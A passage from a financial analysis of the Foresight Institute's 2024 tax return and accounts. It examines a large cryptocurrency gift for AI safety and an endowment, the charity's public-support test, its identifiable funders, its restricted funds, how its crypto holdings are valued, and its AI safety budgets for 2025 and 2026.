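|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $2,917,305 | $8,006,985 | +$5,089,680 |
| Gains on the sale of assets | $228,123 | $743,801 | +$515,678 |
| Conferences and events | $333,833 | $575,642 | +$241,809 |
| Interest and dividends | $14,816 | $17,880 | +$3,064 |
| Royalties and other | $62,936 | $12,326 | −$50,610 |
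| Total | $3,557,013 | $9,356,634 | +$5,799,621 |

The cryptocurrency gift made up 56% of contributions in 2024. Without it, contributions would have been $3,520,897, 21% more than in 2023. Cryptocurrency also produced $618,967 of the gains on asset sales.

Even the 21% increase overstates the growth in Foresight's fundraising, because firm promises count as revenue before the money arrives. Donors owed Foresight $1,062,043 at the end of 2024, compared with $145,556 a year earlier. Excluding the large gift and the increase in pledges, Foresight received about $2.6 million in gifts during 2024, slightly less than in 2023.

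### The cryptocurrency gift

Foresight listed four cryptocurrency entries on Schedule M, the schedule for non-cash gifts. One was large, and the other three totaled $22,452. Siviq's copy of the return shows one contribution for the large entry, so it was most likely a single gift from a single donor.

According to Foresight Institute's accounts, donors restricted $4,491,357 of the year's cryptocurrency gifts to "AI Safety & Endowment" and left only $17,183 unrestricted, so at least $4.47 million of the large gift must have been for those two purposes.

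The accounts don't show how the anonymous donor divided the restricted cryptocurrency between AI safety and the endowment. Foresight had no endowment at the start of 2024 and reported $2,422,198 of contributions to one during the year. Even if all of that came from the restricted cryptocurrency, about $2.07 million remained for AI safety. That would have been enough to pay for the whole AI Safety Program line in 2024 ($1,521,588), with about $550,000 left over.

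### Dependence on large donors

Schedule A has some evidence about who this donor was. To remain a public charity, Foresight must normally get at least a third of its support over five years from the general public, and each donor's gifts count towards that third only up to the 2% cap. The calculation on the 2024 return runs as follows:

| Step | 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Total support | $16,337,148 |
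| Cap per donor (2%) | $326,743 |
| Gifts above the cap, all donors together | $6,557,748 |
| Public support percentage | 52.9% |

The percentage was 75.7% a year earlier. The cap applies to individuals, companies and private foundations, but not to government bodies or other public charities.

A gift from an exempt donor would have raised the percentage, so the sharp fall suggests that the cryptocurrency came directly from a person, company or private foundation. If that donor gave nothing else in the five years, $4,159,345 of the gift was above the cap, or 63% of the total excess. The other $2.4 million came from other large donors or from other gifts by the same donor. The total excess was about ten times the figure for the five years to 2022.

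Foresight is unlikely to lose its charity status. If the same donor gave another $4.5 million and nothing else changed, the percentage would fall to about 42%, still well above a third. The greater risk is to its budget, because Foresight would need several new large donors to replace this one.

### Funders who can be identified

The largest funder with a public record of supporting Foresight is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity best known for its work on the risks of advanced AI. It recommended $1,000,000 for Existential Hope, Foresight's project to build a community around positive visions of the future, according to FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2023). That page dates from July 2023, but FLI's *2022 Grants* lists the project among the 2022 awards.

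The 2022 return implies that no donor subject to the cap had given more than about $746,000 in the previous five years. So either FLI was exempt from the cap as a public charity, or Foresight recorded some of the million dollars after 2022.

In October 2023, Future of Life Institute published a recommendation for another $290,000 to fund Existential Hope and Tech Tree, a programme that maps the steps towards long-term technical goals. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a $485,000 award for expanding Existential Hope. The page appeared in July 2026, but Future of Life Institute's *2025 grants* dates the award to 2025.

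These three figures are recommendations, and FLI may have paid different amounts. The evidence is better for a $247,000 grant to design a course and toolbox on worldbuilding, the practice of imagining future societies in detail, because the grant appears on FLI's own tax return. Siviq reproduces that return, and Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* dates it to 2024.

Jaan Tallinn, whose 2021 donation to the AI Objectives Institute went through Foresight, has also supported Foresight directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended three grants from Tallinn between 2022 and 2025, totaling $306,000. In its 2026 round, it recommended $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn pledged a further $293,000 if Foresight raises money elsewhere.

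| Funder | Award year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2022 | $1,000,000 | Existential Hope |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $290,000 | Existential Hope and Tech Tree |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $247,000 (on its tax return) | Worldbuilding course |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $485,000 | Existential Hope |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2022 | $80,000 | General support |
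| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $51,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $175,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $820,000, plus up to $293,000 in matching funds | General support |

None of this money was specifically for AI safety. Foresight could spend the general support on AI safety grants, nanotechnology prizes or salaries. FLI's grants paid for work on hopeful futures, some of which surely involves AI, but few people would call it AI safety research. The presence of two well-known AI safety funders on the list therefore doesn't show that they paid for the AI safety programme.

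The two funders are not entirely independent of each other either, since Grantable lists Tallinn as a director of FLI.

The two awards for 2024 total $298,000, less than 4% of that year's contributions. The large cryptocurrency gift made up 56%, and neither funder has published a grant close to that size. The remaining 40%, about $3.2 million, also came from unidentified donors.

### What the surplus consists of

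Foresight's surplus in 2024 was $5,607,115, and the cryptocurrency gift equals 80% of it. Much of the surplus is money for later years that Foresight had to count as 2024 revenue.

Foresight's restricted funds grew from $412,722 to $4,214,866 during 2024. Its accounts divide the year-end balance by purpose:

| Restricted fund | Balance at end of 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation (WBE) endowment | $2,027,648 | 48% |
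| AI safety | $1,424,369 | 34% |
| Feynman Prizes | $421,984 | 10% |
| Fellowship | $340,865 | 8% |

The AI safety fund would pay for about 11 months of the AI Safety Program line at the 2024 rate of spending. Foresight treats brain emulation as a route to safer AI, so by its definition the endowment also counts as AI safety funding, and the two funds make up 82% of the total.

If Foresight spent only the income from its $2,027,648 endowment, a 4% return would provide about $81,000 a year, enough for roughly one grant of the average size of the nine research grants it made to US organisations in 2024. But the accounts list the endowment among funds to be spent on a specified purpose, with no mention of keeping the principal forever, so Foresight may be free to spend the principal too.

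The return lists a higher endowment balance, $2,415,102, on Schedule D. That schedule also covers money a charity's own board has set aside, which may account for the extra $387,454.

Nanotechnology received little of Foresight's new money, but its best-known programme, the prizes, is well funded by comparison and hardly needs more. The Feynman fund could pay for two $5,000 prizes a year for 42 years, or two $20,000 prizes a year for more than ten.

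Foresight's unrestricted net assets also grew, by $2,056,122 to $4,667,715, because restricted gifts paid for most of its expenses. During 2024, Foresight counted $3,310,257 of restricted money as spent in line with donors' wishes, equal to 88% of its total expenses. It could therefore save most of its event income, unrestricted gifts and investment gains.

The $3,310,257 is more than all programme expenses, so donors must have let Foresight use some of it for overheads, or some of the restrictions must have expired. The accounts give only the total. A breakdown by purpose would be an excellent check on AI safety spending, including staff time.

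Very little of the surplus was in the bank. The balance sheet on the return shows where it went:

| Asset | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,322,595 | $1,174,281 |
| Listed investments | $1,069,745 | $3,617,093 |
| Pledges and grants receivable | $145,556 | $1,062,043 |
| Other assets, mainly cryptocurrency | $542,010 | $2,996,131 |

Foresight's accounts list $1,595,976 as available for general spending over the next year, about five months of expenses. This figure is cautious because it excludes all of Foresight's cryptocurrency but subtracts all of its restricted funds, some of which it probably held in cryptocurrency. The unrestricted net assets would last about 15 months at the 2024 rate of spending if Foresight could sell its cryptocurrency for at least the value in its accounts.

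### Cryptocurrency at cost

That value may be well out of date. Foresight recorded its cryptocurrency at cost, which for a donated coin means the market price on the day of the gift. Under the rules it followed, a charity must write a coin down when its value falls but can't write it up when its value rises.

At the end of 2024, Foresight held $3,035,112 of cryptocurrency on this basis, including $2,469,220 of bitcoin and $476,779 of ether. Most of the rest was in USD Coin, which tracks the dollar. The price of bitcoin more than doubled during 2024. If Foresight had acquired all of its bitcoin at half the year-end price, the bitcoin would have been worth about $4.9 million, roughly $2.5 million more than the accounts showed.

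The real gap was probably smaller, because Foresight traded a lot during the year. It sold cryptocurrency for $4,757,597, 15% more than its recorded cost. Those sales should have left only about $912,000, at cost, from its opening balance and the year's gifts. Since it ended the year with $3.0 million, it must have acquired about $2.1 million more. It most likely exchanged donated coins for others. An exchange counts as a sale and a purchase, so it resets the recorded cost to that day's price.

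Foresight's general rule is to convert most cryptocurrency gifts into dollars as soon as reasonably possible, and its board must approve any decision to hold them longer. The board therefore appears to have chosen to hold $3.0 million in cryptocurrency at year end, which exposes part of the AI safety money to large price swings.

Starting with its 2025 accounts, Foresight should report bitcoin, ether and similar assets at their current market value. A standard that the US Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in December 2023 requires this for financial years that begin after 15 December 2024. Any gain that had built up by the end of 2024 will be added directly to opening net assets, and later rises and falls will appear in the year's results. So a jump in Foresight's net assets at the start of 2025 would not mean that it had received new donations.

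### Plans for 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Foresight announced an AI safety budget of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, about three to three and a half times the AI Safety Program line for 2024. The AI safety fund would have covered only three to four months of it, so Foresight needed at least another $3 million for the rest of the year. The two identified awards for 2025, from FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, total $660,000, and neither was specifically for AI safety grants. To meet the budget, Foresight would have had to find other large donors or spend much of its reserves.

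It is unclear whether Foresight spent that much, since it had not published its 2025 return or accounts by late November 2026. In a late-2025 newsletter, Foresight Institute (2025) counted 40 projects it had funded with grants that year, including a benchmark by the computer scientist Dawn Song for the security of frontier AI systems. The grants would have had to average $112,500 to reach $4.5 million, the bottom of the announced range. At the 2024 average for research grants to US organisations, about $83,000, they would have cost $3.3 million. That estimate is rough, and some of the 40 projects may have been in other fields, but it suggests that Foresight's grants at least doubled in 2025 without reaching the announced budget.

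The budget for 2026 seems to be lower, at about $3 million a year, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities. The listing is for Foresight's AI nodes, its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and has a deadline of 31 May 2026. Most grants are between $10,000 and $100,000, and successful applicants may also get office space and computing power. If Foresight spent all of the general support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round on the nodes, it would cover 27% of a $3 million budget, or 37% with the full matching pledge.

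The AI nodes also make it harder to separate AI safety from the older programmes. The call covers AI safety, private AI, neurotechnology, longevity, molecular nanotechnology and the use of AI in scientific research. A grant for designing molecular machines with AI could come out of the same $3 million as a grant for securing AI models. Comparing that budget with the AI Safety Program line would therefore overstate the growth in AI safety funding.

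The nodes will also change what the tax returns show. Office space and computing power that Foresight buys for researchers may appear under rent or information technology instead of grants paid. Foresight's rent in 2024 was $2,174, so a large increase on the 2025 or 2026 return would probably reflect the cost of the nodes. Foresight could also report a deficit in those years and still be financially healthy, because it will be spending gifts that it already counted as revenue in 2024.
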